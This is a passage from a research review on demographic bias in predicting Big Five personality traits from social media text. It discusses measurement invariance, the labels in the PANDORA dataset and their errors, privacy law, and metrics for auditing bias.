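The evidence is more reassuring for gender within a single country. *The development and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese Big Five Personality Inventory-15* tested a short Chinese questionnaire on 6,698 men and 4,040 women. CFI never fell by more than .01 as the constraints tightened, whether the comparison was by gender or across four age groups. This shows that the model describes the groups about equally well, though its fit was only moderate to begin with. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* also supports invariance by age and sex, in much smaller samples of 487 students and 500 adults.

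The age results seem inconsistent with the finding by Jackson, Condon and Beck that the traits become less distinct through adulthood. The studies may not conflict, because the Chinese study grouped together everyone aged 40 and over, which could hide changes late in life, and with only 15 statements a model has little chance of detecting that traits have become less distinct. Comparing scores between women and men therefore looks safer than comparing them between the young and the old, and both look safer than comparing them between countries.

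### A closer match to biased scores

A model trained on biased scores learns the bias if the text reveals who has it. Write the self-report score as the trait level plus a bias that depends on country. The best prediction of that score from text is then

expected trait level given the text + expected bias given the text

Once the words identify the country, the second term is the whole bias. More data or a stronger model will estimate it more precisely.

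Take two countries of equal size with the same average level of a trait, and suppose that response style makes self-report scores 0.5 standard deviations higher in one of them. One model ignores every sign of country, and its predictions correlate with the trait itself at .40. Another makes the same predictions but adds 0.25 for users in the higher-scoring country and subtracts 0.25 for the rest. With no other error in the questionnaire, the correlations are:

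| Correlation of predictions with | Model that ignores country | Model that uses country |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report score | .39 | .46 |
| Trait itself | .40 | .34 |

The second row follows from the spread of the predictions. Least-squares predictions that correlate at .40 with the trait have a standard deviation of 0.40. Adding the country difference increases the standard deviation to √(0.16 + 0.0625) = 0.47 without adding any information about the trait, so the correlation falls to 0.16 / 0.47 = .34. Because a researcher has only the self-report scores to test against, they would choose the worse measure of personality. The two models rank people identically within each country.

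Judging prompted language models against questionnaire scores raises the same difficulty, even though the models don't train on those scores. In the Italian Facebook study described earlier, Marengo and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated users well below their self-reports on agreeableness and conscientiousness and somewhat above them on extraversion. Three-quarters of the users were women, and most were aged 18 to 25. The gaps in average scores could have arisen because the models misjudged Italian posts, because the users described themselves generously, or because they compared themselves with other young Italians.

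### Moving trait models between languages and countries

There is little direct evidence on how well Big Five text models transfer between cultures. In *GlobalTrait*, Siddique, Bertero and Fung (2018) used tweets by 152 English, 110 Spanish, 38 Italian and 34 Dutch users and sorted people into high and low scorers on each trait. They first rotated word vectors for the four languages so that words with similar meanings lay close together. For each language and trait, they trained a second rotation to move the words typical of high scorers towards the corresponding English words. They also trained a network to distinguish the rotated vectors from English ones, and adjusted the rotation until the network could no longer do so.

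Siddique and colleagues conclude that people express the same trait through different words in different languages. The words that marked conscientiousness included "research", "work" and "project" in English, *gobierno* (government) in Spanish, and *raadscommissie* (council committee) and *ambtenaren* (civil servants) in Dutch. But the sample had 34 Dutch users, so a word like *raadscommissie* could come from one or two people who work in local government.

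The second rotation raised F-scores by an average of 4.2 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with the same type of neural network trained on one language. Average scores rose from 71.1 to 74.6 in Spanish, from 68.1 to 68.2 in Italian and from 68.4 to 77.5 in Dutch. The paper's headline gain of 8.4 points is measured against a simpler classifier, so about half of it comes from the change of classifier. The Dutch gain amounts to roughly three more people classified correctly. The trait scores also came from the BFI-10, the questionnaire in the table above with no support for invariance across countries.

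Older experiments suggest that models lose accuracy when the source of the text or of the scores changes, even without a change of culture. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021) describes a test by Akrami and colleagues, who trained a model on forum posts that psychology students had rated for personality and applied it to two sets of texts with self-report scores. R² was below zero for every prediction, so guessing the average would have been more accurate. In another experiment, on Facebook posts and transcribed speech, accuracy fell from .67 to .60 in one direction and from .61 to .53 in the other. Studies that test models in a different country usually also change the platform and questionnaire, so culture may not explain the whole loss.

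More recent work has used translation to make up for missing data. In *Cross-Lingual Attention Distillation with Personality-Informed Generative Augmentation for Multilingual Personality Recognition*, Tan, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate an English personality dataset into Japanese, Chinese, Malay and French, then trained one model across the languages. This can help a model process Japanese text, but the topics, habits of self-disclosure and questionnaire scores still come from the people in the English dataset. Good results on the translated text would therefore not show that the model works for people who grew up in Japan.

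Language can also affect the model doing the rating. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored dialogues that a language model wrote from matching English and Japanese prompts, and it rated emotionally expressive chat as more neurotic in English than in Japanese. No human personalities were involved, so the difference could come from how the first model writes in each language or from how Gemini rates each language.

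Other studies have looked for effect modification, where a trait is expressed differently in different countries. *Modeling Personality vs. Modeling Personalidad* (2019), which built trait models from phone data in five countries, cites earlier research on daily social interaction in which extraversion was associated with the total amount of interaction in the United States, but no Big Five trait predicted it in Germany. In *Social Interactions Mediated by the Internet and the Big-Five*, Mercado, Hume and colleagues (2023) examined messages that 142 students in Italy, Mongolia, the United Kingdom and Paraguay sent through a chatbot for asking and offering help. The correlation between extraversion and the length of a student's answers ranged from −.05 at one university to .17 at another. Mercado and colleagues consider the sample too small to settle whether culture matters, and they suspect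 that translating the messages into English changed their length. They also calculated the correlations across thousands of individual messages from only a few dozen students per site, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

### Depression language among Black and White Americans

The clearest evidence that language can relate to a psychological measure differently across ethnic groups comes from depression research, not work on the Big Five. Rai and colleagues recruited 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half White, matched on age and gender. Participants shared their status updates and filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire on depression severity.

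Earlier research had repeatedly linked depression to frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". Rai and colleagues found the link among White participants but not among Black ones. Use of these words varied about as much in both groups, so a lack of variation can't explain the difference. Five topics of negative emotion, including self-criticism and despair, were also linked to depression among White participants but not among Black ones.

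They then trained one model on each group and tested both on both groups, using similar amounts of text. The table gives correlations between predicted and self-reported depression.

| Training data | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | .392 | .132 |
| Black participants | .204 | .126 |

The model trained on Black participants did poorly on other Black participants, no better than the model trained on White participants. This suggests that a lack of Black users in the training data was not the only problem. Features based on BERT, an older pretrained language model, gave the same pattern with lower correlations. With about 434 people in each group, the gap between .392 and .126 is unlikely to be due to chance. But each model learned from only a few hundred people, and a much larger Black sample might reveal signs of depression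 that this one was too small to show.

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they did not measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replies that the public setting of Facebook posts may be responsible, because people who face prejudice have more reason to keep signs of mental illness for private conversations. A lack of invariance could also lower the correlations, if the questionnaire measured depression less accurately among Black participants.

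Black participants also used "I" more often overall, so a model that gave the word the same positive weight for everyone would tend to overestimate their depression. The word would not help the model distinguish depressed from non-depressed Black participants. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) discusses earlier classifiers that inferred more depression among Black and Hispanic people than among White people, contrary to previous US estimates. Pronouns could have contributed to that result, but so could differences in who uses the platform.

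If neuroticism shows in language the way depression does, trait models may have the same fault. Testing for it would require Big Five scores and ethnicity labels for the same users. The depression finding still needs replication. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, a later study of autobiographical narratives, calls it "emerging evidence".

First language can also change what a word count measures, because grammars differ. In *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, first-person singular pronouns contributed little to a model of depression on Weibo. Depressed users often left out the subject of a sentence, as Chinese grammar allows, and Chinese speakers also use the word for "I" to show closeness to the person they are addressing. Counts of "I" in Chinese and English are therefore not equivalent, even when the translation is exact.

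## Where demographic labels come from and what limits them

Researchers need to know each user's gender to check whether using the word "I" relates to neuroticism in the same way among women and men. Online text rarely comes with that information, so they ask users for it, search for it or guess it. Each method introduces its own errors.

### Sources of labels and their errors

The most direct way to get demographic labels is to ask users for them. Users of myPersonality, a Facebook project, gave their gender and age alongside their questionnaire answers. Self-reported labels are usually right, apart from typing mistakes and false birth dates, but they are only as detailed as the form. A form with two boxes for gender has no accurate answer for some people, and a country field doesn't record first language or ethnicity.

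Researchers can also take labels from what people write about themselves. Many Reddit communities let users add flair, a short tag beside the username that may give their gender, year of birth or native language. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media*, used flair to study authorship attribution, which means working out which of several people wrote a text. They couldn't tell whether a flair described someone's sex or gender, because conventions differ between communities. Searching posts for sentences such as "I'm 18 years old" finds more labels, but it also picks up jokes, quotations and statements years out of date.

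Annotators can label people who have not described themselves, but they have to guess from a name, a photograph or the writing. An annotator who associates cars with men may label a woman who writes about cars as a man. The label then depends partly on the same words that the personality model uses.

Name lists assign a gender to each first name, but Wyss and Overdorf call first names an unreliable proxy. Andrea, for instance, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany, so a list compiled in one country mislabels people from the other. The method also fails on Reddit, where most users don't show their real names.

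Classifiers predict the label from the text, so they can label everyone. They identify gender correctly about 90% of the time on Reddit, but Wyss and Overdorf note that such classifiers generally overfit the kind of text they were trained on. Their accuracy may therefore drop on another platform.

### How label errors leave confounding in place

Suppose a predicted score and a self-report score both correlate with gender, and a researcher controls for a gender label that is sometimes wrong. If the errors are random, the share of the gender confounding that remains is

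share left = 1 − ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the label and actual gender. In a sample that is half women and half men, with errors equally common for both, ρ equals 2a − 1, where a is the proportion of correct labels.

| Correct labels | ρ | Confounding left |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | .97 | 6% |
| 95% | .90 | 19% |
| 90% | .80 | 36% |
| 80% | .60 | 64% |

If gender labels are 90% accurate, one in ten people labelled as women is a man. Gender therefore still varies within that group, with a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is 36% of the 0.25 variance in the whole sample. This remaining variance can still create an association between the two scores.

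In the earlier neuroticism example, controlling for gender reduced the correlation between predicted and self-report scores from .31 to .25. With labels that are 90% accurate, the correlation would fall only to .27, so a researcher would underestimate how much of the model's accuracy came from gender.

Age labels can have the same problem even when every label is correct. If ages follow a normal distribution and a researcher records only whether someone is above or below the median, the label correlates with age at .80. Controlling for this label again leaves 36% of the confounding, because people within each half still differ in age.

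The formula doesn't hold when the errors are related to personality, as they were for the gender classifier that Gjurković and colleagues tested on PANDORA. Its labels contain some information about agreeableness as well as gender. Controlling for them would leave some gender confounding in the predicted scores and remove some of the personality signal.

### How PANDORA got its labels

PANDORA is the main public dataset that combines Big Five scores with demographic labels. It contains 17.6 million Reddit comments by 10,288 users, of whom 9,084 have a Myers-Briggs type but most have no Big Five scores. Gjurković and a colleague had first found users who displayed a Myers-Briggs type in their flair. They discarded unclear flairs, such as "ENXJ", and users whose flairs gave conflicting types. To find more people with rare types, they searched comments for statements like "I am an ESTJ".

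Big Five scores were harder to collect because people post them in comments, in many formats. Gjurković and colleagues searched for comments containing "agreeableness", "openness" and "extraversion", the trait names that users were most likely to spell correctly. They identified the test from a link in the post above and extracted the scores with search patterns written for each test. The patterns worked for about 80% of the comments, and the researchers extracted the rest by hand. This gave them scores for 1,027 users.

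Other comments had no link to a test, so the researchers trained a classifier to identify the test from the wording of the results. The classifier reached an F1 score of .814, and using it added about 600 users, for a total of 1,608. The researchers excluded results from services that predict personality from text, because a new model trained on those results would have learned to reproduce an older model's predictions.

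To label gender, age and location, the team read users' flairs by hand and searched their comments for statements about age and gender. These labels are probably quite accurate. A simple automatic rule that the team later used, which looked for "/f/" or "/m/" in flairs, had a precision of 98.5% on PANDORA.

Age labels are less certain because age changes. If someone reported several ages, the researchers kept the latest, but the comments go back to 2015, so a user labelled 24 may have written some of them at 20.

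### What the counts allow

Most users who have Big Five scores lack at least one of the demographic labels.

| Label | All users | Users with Big Five scores | Share of the 1,608 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3,084 | 599 | 37% |
| Women | 1,331 | 232 | 14% |
| Men | 1,753 | 367 | 23% |
| Age | 2,324 | 638 | 40% |
| Country | 2,146 | 235 | 15% |
| Region of the US or Canada | 852 | 74 | 5% |

These numbers are large enough for a rough check of accuracy within each gender. If predicted and self-report scores correlate at .27 among the 232 women, the 95% confidence interval runs from .15 to .39. Comparing women with men is harder, because the true correlations would need to differ by about .22, such as .38 and .16, to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The gap between White and Black participants in Rai and colleagues' depression models was slightly larger than that, but a smaller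 gap would often go undetected.

Gjurković and colleagues controlled for gender and age together in a study of how often people write about philosophy. The study included 273 men and 157 women whose gender, age and Big Five scores were known. Their average age was 27, with a standard deviation of 8 years, so the data contain little evidence about older adults.

Too few people have all three labels to support an analysis by gender, age and country together. If having a country label is unrelated to having the other labels, only about 63 of these 430 people have one. The true number could be higher, because users who disclose one thing often disclose another, but it can't exceed 235. Dividing the sample by two genders, three age bands and two groups of countries makes 12 cells, averaging 5 to 20 people each. Even with 20 people in a cell, a correlation of .27 has a 95% confidence interval from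 −.20 to .64.

Comparing individual countries is not realistic either. Just over half of all PANDORA users with a country label are American. If those who also have Big Five scores are distributed across countries in the same way, they include about 120 Americans, 18 Britons and 6 Germans. A researcher could compare Americans with everyone else, but the second group would combine many cultures.

Missing demographic labels matter less for training than for testing, because a researcher can train a trait model on any of the 1,608 users and then check it on held-out users whose gender or age is known.

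### Trait scores from many tests

The Big Five scores also have problems, partly because they come from different tests. About 700 users took a test on the commercial site Truity, and about 410 took one called Understand Myself. The rest took at least nine other tests, including HEXACO, which measures six traits rather than five.

Users also reported their results in different forms. Some gave raw scores or percentiles, while others gave only words such as "average" or "high", which the researchers converted to numbers from 0 to 100. Average agreeableness was 50.1 among 155 users who gave descriptions and 42.4 among 365 who gave percentiles. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 5.2-point gap between women and men. The two sets of users may really differ in agreeableness, but the conversion could also have caused some of the gap.

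Percentiles add another difficulty because some tests use a shared norm for everyone and others use separate norms by gender and age. Suppose women score 0.4 standard deviations higher on neuroticism, and a woman and a man give identical answers midway between the two averages. Both are at the 50th percentile on a shared norm, but on separate norms the woman is at the 42nd and the man at the 58th.

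Some of this adjustment seems to have happened in PANDORA, where the gender gaps are smaller than expected. A difference of 0.4 standard deviations should put women about 11 percentile points above men on a shared norm. In PANDORA, women average 51.6 for neuroticism and men average 46.9, a gap of 4.7 points with a standard error of about 2.6. The agreeableness gap of 5.2 points is also smaller than the 10 points implied by the international survey, though chance could explain this difference. The gaps may also be small because Reddit attracts women and men who differ less than those in the general population.

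Partial adjustment makes later corrections less reliable. For example, half the users in a dataset might be scored against a shared norm, on which women score 11 points higher than men, and the other half against separate norms for men and women, which leave no gap. If a researcher subtracts the average gap of 5.5 points from every woman's score, the overall gap disappears, but women on the shared norm still average 5.5 points above the men, and women on separate norms now average 5.5 points below them.

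The best remedy would be to estimate the gap separately for each test, but the samples are too small. If Understand Myself accounts for the same share of gender-labelled users as of all scored users, it has about 150 of them. The standard error of the gender gap would then be about 5 points, so a gap of 11 points would be barely distinguishable from no gap.

### Who discloses and who is left out

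People with labels differ from people without them. Gjurković reports that PANDORA users with a gender label wrote about 2,600 comments each on average, while the others wrote about 1,480. This is partly because each comment is another chance to mention one's gender. A model tested only on labelled users has more text per person, so it may seem more accurate than it would be for everyone else.

Disclosure may also depend on personality. Among users with Big Five scores, those with a gender label average about 42 for conscientiousness, and those without one average about 39. The difference is roughly twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with five traits to compare. Still, even a modest relation between disclosure and a trait can create a false gender gap.

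For example, suppose half of men score 40 on neuroticism and half score 60, so the average is 50. If 40% of the calmer men reveal their gender but only 20% of the more anxious men do, the average among men with labels is 46.7. If disclosure among women doesn't depend on neuroticism, the data will exaggerate the gap between women and men by 3.3 points, and adding more users collected the same way won't correct the error.

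PANDORA has no labels for non-binary people. Gjurković and colleagues acknowledge that gender is not binary, but they limited their analysis to women and men to get a more balanced dataset. As a result, researchers cannot use PANDORA to test whether trait models work for non-binary users. A correction that estimates one adjustment for women and another for men also has no adjustment for non-binary users.

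Wyss and Overdorf show that broader labels are possible. Of the 6,982 Reddit users in their gender dataset, 1,149 described themselves as "trans*", partly because the researchers included communities about transgender issues. But they removed people whose flair fitted more than one of their three categories, and had no separate category for non-binary users. Someone whose flair included both "woman" and "trans" could therefore have been removed.

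### Other datasets with trait and demographic labels

Few datasets other than PANDORA combine text, personality labels and demographics. In *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2023) used the English part of one, PAN 2015, which comes from a data science competition, to check ChatGPT's predictions by gender and age. The table lists the main alternatives.

| Dataset | Personality labels | Demographic labels | Text | Access |
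|---|---|---|---|---|
| myPersonality | Big Five | Gender, age | Facebook posts by about 75,000 users | Closed since about 2018, apart from a 250-user sample |
| PAN 2015 | Big Five, from the BFI-10 | Gender, age | Tweets in English (294 users), Spanish, Italian and Dutch | Public |
| TwiSty | Myers-Briggs | Gender | Tweets by 18,168 users in German, Italian, Dutch, French, Portuguese and Spanish | Accessible as of 2025 |
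| SOBR | Myers-Briggs | Gender, age | Reddit posts | Offered to researchers |

The larger public datasets use Myers-Briggs types, which are a poor substitute for the Big Five. In PANDORA, being an "introverted" type correlates with Big Five extraversion at −.75, but none of the four Myers-Briggs dimensions correlates with neuroticism more strongly than −.34. TwiSty and SOBR are therefore of little use for studying neuroticism, the trait with the largest gender gap.

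PAN 2015 has real Big Five scores but very few people. Ji and colleagues set aside a tenth of the English users for testing, or about 30 people. Even perfect demographic labels would not allow a useful comparison of women and men in a group that small.

The myPersonality sample is small too. Di Cursi and colleagues describe it as 10,000 entries by 250 users, and requiring at least 25 posts per user left them with 125 users. The full dataset became unavailable because of privacy concerns around the time of the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

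Newer collections are often private. *Personality-Enhanced Social Recommendations in SAMI* (2025) matched the forum introductions of 226 students at Georgia Tech with their answers to the BFI-44, but the university owns the data and restricts access. Marengo and colleagues had trait scores, sex and age for 1,214 Italian Facebook users, which shows that researchers can still collect suitable data by recruiting people directly.

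Extending PANDORA would be difficult. Reddit once gave developers open access to its data but now decides case by case, and researchers could use Pushshift, a service for searching old comments, only until 2023. Reddit's own interface also returns only the latest 1,000 threads in a community. Wyss and Overdorf got around that limit by finding the addresses of older threads in the Internet Archive, which gave them up to 22 times as many threads. The threads still lacked trait scores, which people would have to provide by taking a questionnaire or posting their results.

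### Consent and privacy

The students at Georgia Tech agreed to let researchers use their answers and posts, but the people in PANDORA did not give individual consent. Gjurković and colleagues relied on an ethics code that lets psychologists study archived material without consent if disclosure would not put people at risk and the researchers protect confidentiality. They also cited Reddit's user agreement, in which users accept that their comments are public. A university ethics board approved the study, and the team removes content when a user asks.

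People who mention their age in one community and their personality test results in another may not expect anyone to combine them. A 34-year-old woman in a small city is easier to identify when a dataset combines her age, gender, location and personality scores, especially if it also includes thousands of her comments. Removing her username doesn't prevent this, because someone can search for the exact text of her comments.

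Writing style can also identify a person. Given about 5,000 words by each of 16 Reddit users, Wyss and Overdorf's system matched new comments to the right user roughly 70% of the time. When the researchers removed the true author from the candidates, the system tended to choose someone of the same gender, age group or language background. A person can therefore be blamed for an anonymous comment they didn't write because they share demographic traits with its author.

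Open datasets let other researchers check a bias estimate, but restricted ones better protect participants from these risks. One compromise is to keep the data on a secure server and let outside researchers run analyses there.

### European rules on gender, age and ethnicity

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gender and age are ordinary personal data. Researchers still need a legal basis for using them, such as consent, and must keep them secure and collect no more than necessary. Ethnic origin belongs to the "special categories" of data, along with health and political opinions. The law generally prohibits using such data, with exceptions that include explicit consent, information that people have clearly made public themselves, and some scientific research with legal safeguards.

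This makes ethnicity labels much harder to obtain than gender labels. If someone writes "I'm Black" in a public post, a researcher may be able to rely on the exception for public information. The exception doesn't apply when a classifier guesses ethnicity from someone's name or dialect, because the person never disclosed their ethnicity. A label that marks someone as transgender also needs particular care, since it may reveal health information. Country is ordinary personal data, which helps explain why researchers so often use it in place of ethnicity.

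Article 4a of the EU's AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets providers of high-risk AI systems use special-category data "exceptionally" when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Recruitment systems count as high-risk. A company that sells predicted conscientiousness scores to employers could therefore use ethnicity labels to check whether its model underrates some groups, provided it protects the people concerned.

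The permission does not give researchers a new source of data. An earlier version of the rule, Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act, required companies to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They also could not share the labels with other parties and had to delete them after correcting the bias. Those conditions suit an internal audit better than a shared dataset like PANDORA. The Act also excludes AI systems built solely for scientific research, so university teams generally have to rely on the GDPR's exceptions.

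Article 4a comes from a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The package covers both the AI Act and the GDPR (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities responded in January 2026 by asking lawmakers to allow the use of sensitive data for bias testing only when strictly necessary and within clear limits.

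The AI Act amendments are now law. The EU adopted them on 8 July 2026 and published them on 24 July (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Member states agreed on their negotiating position on the GDPR amendments on 21 October 2026 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), but on 17 November netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described these changes as planned. The member states' version would make it easier to train AI on personal data, but they still have to agree on a final text with the European Parliament. Until then, the existing GDPR rules apply to anyone who wants to add ethnicity labels to a personality dataset.

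## Using labels to measure demographic bias

With demographic labels, researchers can audit a trait model by comparing its predicted scores with people's self-report scores in each group. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias* (Tay, Woo and colleagues) calls a model biased if people from different groups with the same self-report score get different predicted scores, or if the model is more accurate for one group than another. A difference between groups' average predicted scores doesn't by itself show bias, because the groups may really differ in the trait.

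The audit requires data from people who were not in the training set. In the formulas below, s is a person's self-report score and p is their predicted score.

### What text adds to demographics

The audit starts with a baseline that uses no text. Researchers predict the trait from demographics alone and calculate how much of the variance in self-report scores this explains:

baseline prediction = a + b × gender + c × age

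R² = 1 − sum of (s − prediction)² / sum of (s − average s)²

This baseline can be strong. In the earlier estimates, neuroticism correlated at .196 with gender and at about −.22 with age. If gender and age are uncorrelated, together they explain .196² + .22² = 8.7% of the variance in neuroticism, equivalent to a correlation of .29. Schwartz and colleagues' text model reached .31. The age correlation is probably overestimated, but the comparison shows that a correlation of .31 means little without a baseline.

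The next step is to add the predicted score to the regression and calculate the gain:

gain = R² with gender, age and p − R² with gender and age

In the earlier example, the predicted score correlated at .31 with self-reported neuroticism and at .50 with gender. Gender alone explains 3.8% of the variance in self-reported neuroticism, the predicted score alone 9.6%, and the two together 9.8%. Adding the predicted score to gender therefore explains another 6.0 percentage points, well below the 9.6% that the score explains alone. A drop like this is a sign of confounding. However, the gain can understate the value of the text because it excludes all the overlap between the score and gender. Some of that overlap may come from words like "worried" that reflect the trait itself.

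Gjurković and colleagues similarly used demographics as controls, but with self-reported trait scores instead of predicted ones. They measured how often 430 Reddit users wrote philosophical words, then added predictors to a regression in five steps.

| Predictors added | Variance explained so far | Gender coefficient | Openness coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and age | 7% | −.26 | |
| Big Five scores | 12% | −.24 | .20 |
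| Positive and negative emotion words | 22% | −.20 | .19 |
| Insight words | 34% | −.19 | .15 |
| Reading difficulty of the comments | 43% | −.17 | .10 |

Men used more philosophical words than women, and age made almost no difference. Openness still predicted philosophical vocabulary with gender and age held constant, so those two variables don't account for the link.

The later steps are harder to interpret. Open people may use insight words and complex sentences because they are open. If so, controlling for these features removes part of openness's effect, and the fall in its coefficient from .20 to .10 doesn't mean that half the link was confounded. The regression also assumed that each trait had the same slope for women and men, so it could not detect effect modification by gender.

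### Comparing accuracy and errors between groups

The within-group correlation is the correlation between p and s among the members of one group:

r(group) = covariance of p and s in the group / (SD of p in the group × SD of s in the group)

Researchers can use demographic labels to calculate the correlation between predicted and measured personality scores separately for each group. Gender doesn't vary among women, so it can't contribute to the correlation for women. If the correlations within each gender are lower than the correlation for everyone together, gender was inflating the model's accuracy. A difference between the groups' correlations, like the one Rai and colleagues found between White and Black participants in depression prediction, suggests effect modification, meaning that the relationship between language and the predicted trait depends on the group. For age, researchers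 have to divide people into bands, and some confounding remains because age still varies within each band.

The mean error shows whether a model overestimates or underestimates a group:

mean error(group) = average of (p − s) in the group

Subtracting men's mean error from women's gives the gender gap in predicted scores minus the gap in self-report scores. A positive difference in neuroticism, for example, means the model exaggerates how much higher women score than men. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* applies the same measure to prompted models. When researchers test a model on a new sample, mean errors can also reveal a selection problem, for example if the model overestimates older people's extraversion.

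Positive and negative errors can cancel out, so an audit also needs their average size:

error size(group) = average of |p − s| in the group

A larger value for one group means individual predictions are less precise for that group. This can result from effect modification, noisier questionnaire answers, or less text per person.

Tay and colleagues also suggest a regression that compares people with the same self-report score:

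p = a + b × s + c × group + d × (s × group)

If self-report scores are centred on zero, c is the difference in predicted scores between two people from different groups who both have average self-report scores. The last coefficient, d, shows whether predicted scores rise more steeply with self-report scores in one group than in the other, which would be another sign of effect modification.

None of these metrics can detect measurement bias in the questionnaire, because they all treat the self-report score as correct. In the earlier example of two countries with different response styles, the model that used country would have no mean error in either country, even though it was the worse measure of the trait. To detect this bias, researchers need invariance tests or a separate measure of personality, such as ratings by friends.

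### How well predicted scores reveal gender or age

The last step tests for leakage. For gender, a common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which for a single score is

AUC = probability that a random woman's p is higher than a random man's

An AUC of .5 means that the score separates women and men no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference between the group means divided by the within-group standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For age, researchers can use its correlation with p.

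Predicted scores will inevitably leak some demographic information if the trait itself differs between groups, so the amount of leakage needs a benchmark. In *Self-reported binary gender prediction from personality traits*, Cho, Chen and Wallraven (2026) trained classifiers to identify gender from the questionnaire scores of 18,062 people and reached an AUC of about .68 using all five traits. If a text model's five predicted scores give a much higher AUC, gender is easier to infer from them than from self-reported scores.

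With the earlier neuroticism figures, the AUC is .61 for self-report scores and .79 for predicted scores. An auditor should calculate both AUCs on the same test users, because gender gaps vary between samples. In Cho and colleagues' data, which came from volunteers who took a test online, the largest gender gap was in agreeableness (d = 0.47).

### Why the measures can disagree

When groups really differ in a trait, the mean error and the same-score comparison can give different results. As in the earlier neuroticism example, a model can be right on average for both women and men and still give a woman a higher score than a man with the same self-report score. An auditor has to decide which test matters for the intended use.

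Correlations also depend on how much scores vary within a group. If a model's within-group correlation is .40 in one group, and self-report scores in another group are 30% less spread out, the correlation there falls to about .29 even if the model works in the same way. Errors can be smaller in a group with less variation, even when the predictions are useless for ranking its members. If a group's self-report scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the model does no better than guessing the average, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.5 points. In a group with a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of .40, the typical error is 0.92 points.

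Tay and colleagues point out that errors can also offset each other within a group. A model may overestimate extraversion in less extraverted women and underestimate it in more extraverted women, leaving a mean error of zero for women as a group.

A system can be equally accurate across demographic groups and still make mistakes that follow a demographic pattern. Wyss and Overdorf studied authorship attribution, a different task from trait prediction, and found that age, gender and native language had little or no influence on classification. Their system's wrong guesses still showed the demographic pattern described earlier.

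### A small shift and a strict cut-off

A hypothetical example shows how much a small mean error can matter. Groups A and B are the same size and have the same distribution of true trait scores, and the self-report scores are free of error. Within each group, predicted and self-report scores correlate at .40. The groups differ only in that the model's predictions for group A are too high, on average, by 0.3 standard deviations of predicted scores.

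At this level of accuracy, the standard deviation of the predictions is only 0.4 times that of the trait, so the shift is 0.12 standard deviations on the trait's scale. On a five-point questionnaire with a standard deviation of 0.75, that is 0.09 points. An employer then selects the 10% of people with the highest predicted scores.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Within-group correlation | .40 | .40 |
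| Mean error, in trait standard deviations | +0.12 | 0 |
| Average error size, in trait standard deviations | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Selected in the top 10% | 12.6% | 7.4% |

About 63% of the people selected come from group A, although the groups have equal traits. The correlation for everyone is still .396, so a researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the imbalance. It grows as the cut-off gets stricter, with group A making up 56% of the top half and 69% of the top 1%.

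A shift like this is hard to detect by comparing mean errors. With 232 women and 367 men, as in PANDORA, the difference in mean error would have a standard error of 0.077, so a true difference of 0.12 would usually not reach statistical significance. The regression that compares people with the same self-report score is much more sensitive because predicted scores vary far less than individual errors. The standard error of its group coefficient would be about 0.031.

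A difference in spread can have a similar effect without any mean error. Suppose the two groups have the same average predicted score, but group B's scores are 20% less spread out. Group A then supplies about 62% of the top 10%. The mean errors are zero and the AUC is .5, so neither reveals the problem. An auditor who knows how the scores will be used should therefore also calculate selection rates at the actual cut-off.

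### PANDORA's audit of a gender classifier

In their audit on PANDORA, Gjurković and colleagues tested whether personality explains errors in predicting gender, rather than whether gender explains errors in predicting personality. They sampled equal numbers of women and men from other Reddit users, 24,954 in all, and trained a logistic regression on 80% of them. The model's input for each user was weighted counts of words and short phrases, compressed into 500 numbers.

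The classifier was 89.9% accurate on the remaining users in that sample and 89.3% accurate on the 3,084 PANDORA users with gender labels. In PANDORA it misclassified 14.4% of women and 8.1% of men, a statistically significant difference.

The researchers then compared the misclassified users with the others on age, the Big Five and the four Myers-Briggs dimensions, each of which sorts people into two types. "Thinking" types prefer to decide by logic, while "feeling" types give more weight to values and other people. "Perceiving" types like to keep their plans open, while "judging" types like to settle them. In PANDORA, thinking types tend to be less agreeable, and perceiving types tend to be less conscientious (a correlation of −.58). The table shows the variables that differed significantly between the two groups for at least one gender.

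| | Women, correct | Women, misclassified | Men, correct | Men, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking types | 47% | 64% | 61% | 29% |
| Perceiving types | 39% | 56% | 53% | 39% |
| Average extraversion percentile | 40.7 | 36.4 | 36.7 | 49.6 |
| Average age | 26.8 | 25.8 | 25.5 | 26.9 |

Women who were thinking or perceiving types were more likely to be misclassified as men, and men who were feeling or judging types were more likely to be misclassified as women. Men who were more extraverted and women who were younger were also misclassified more often.

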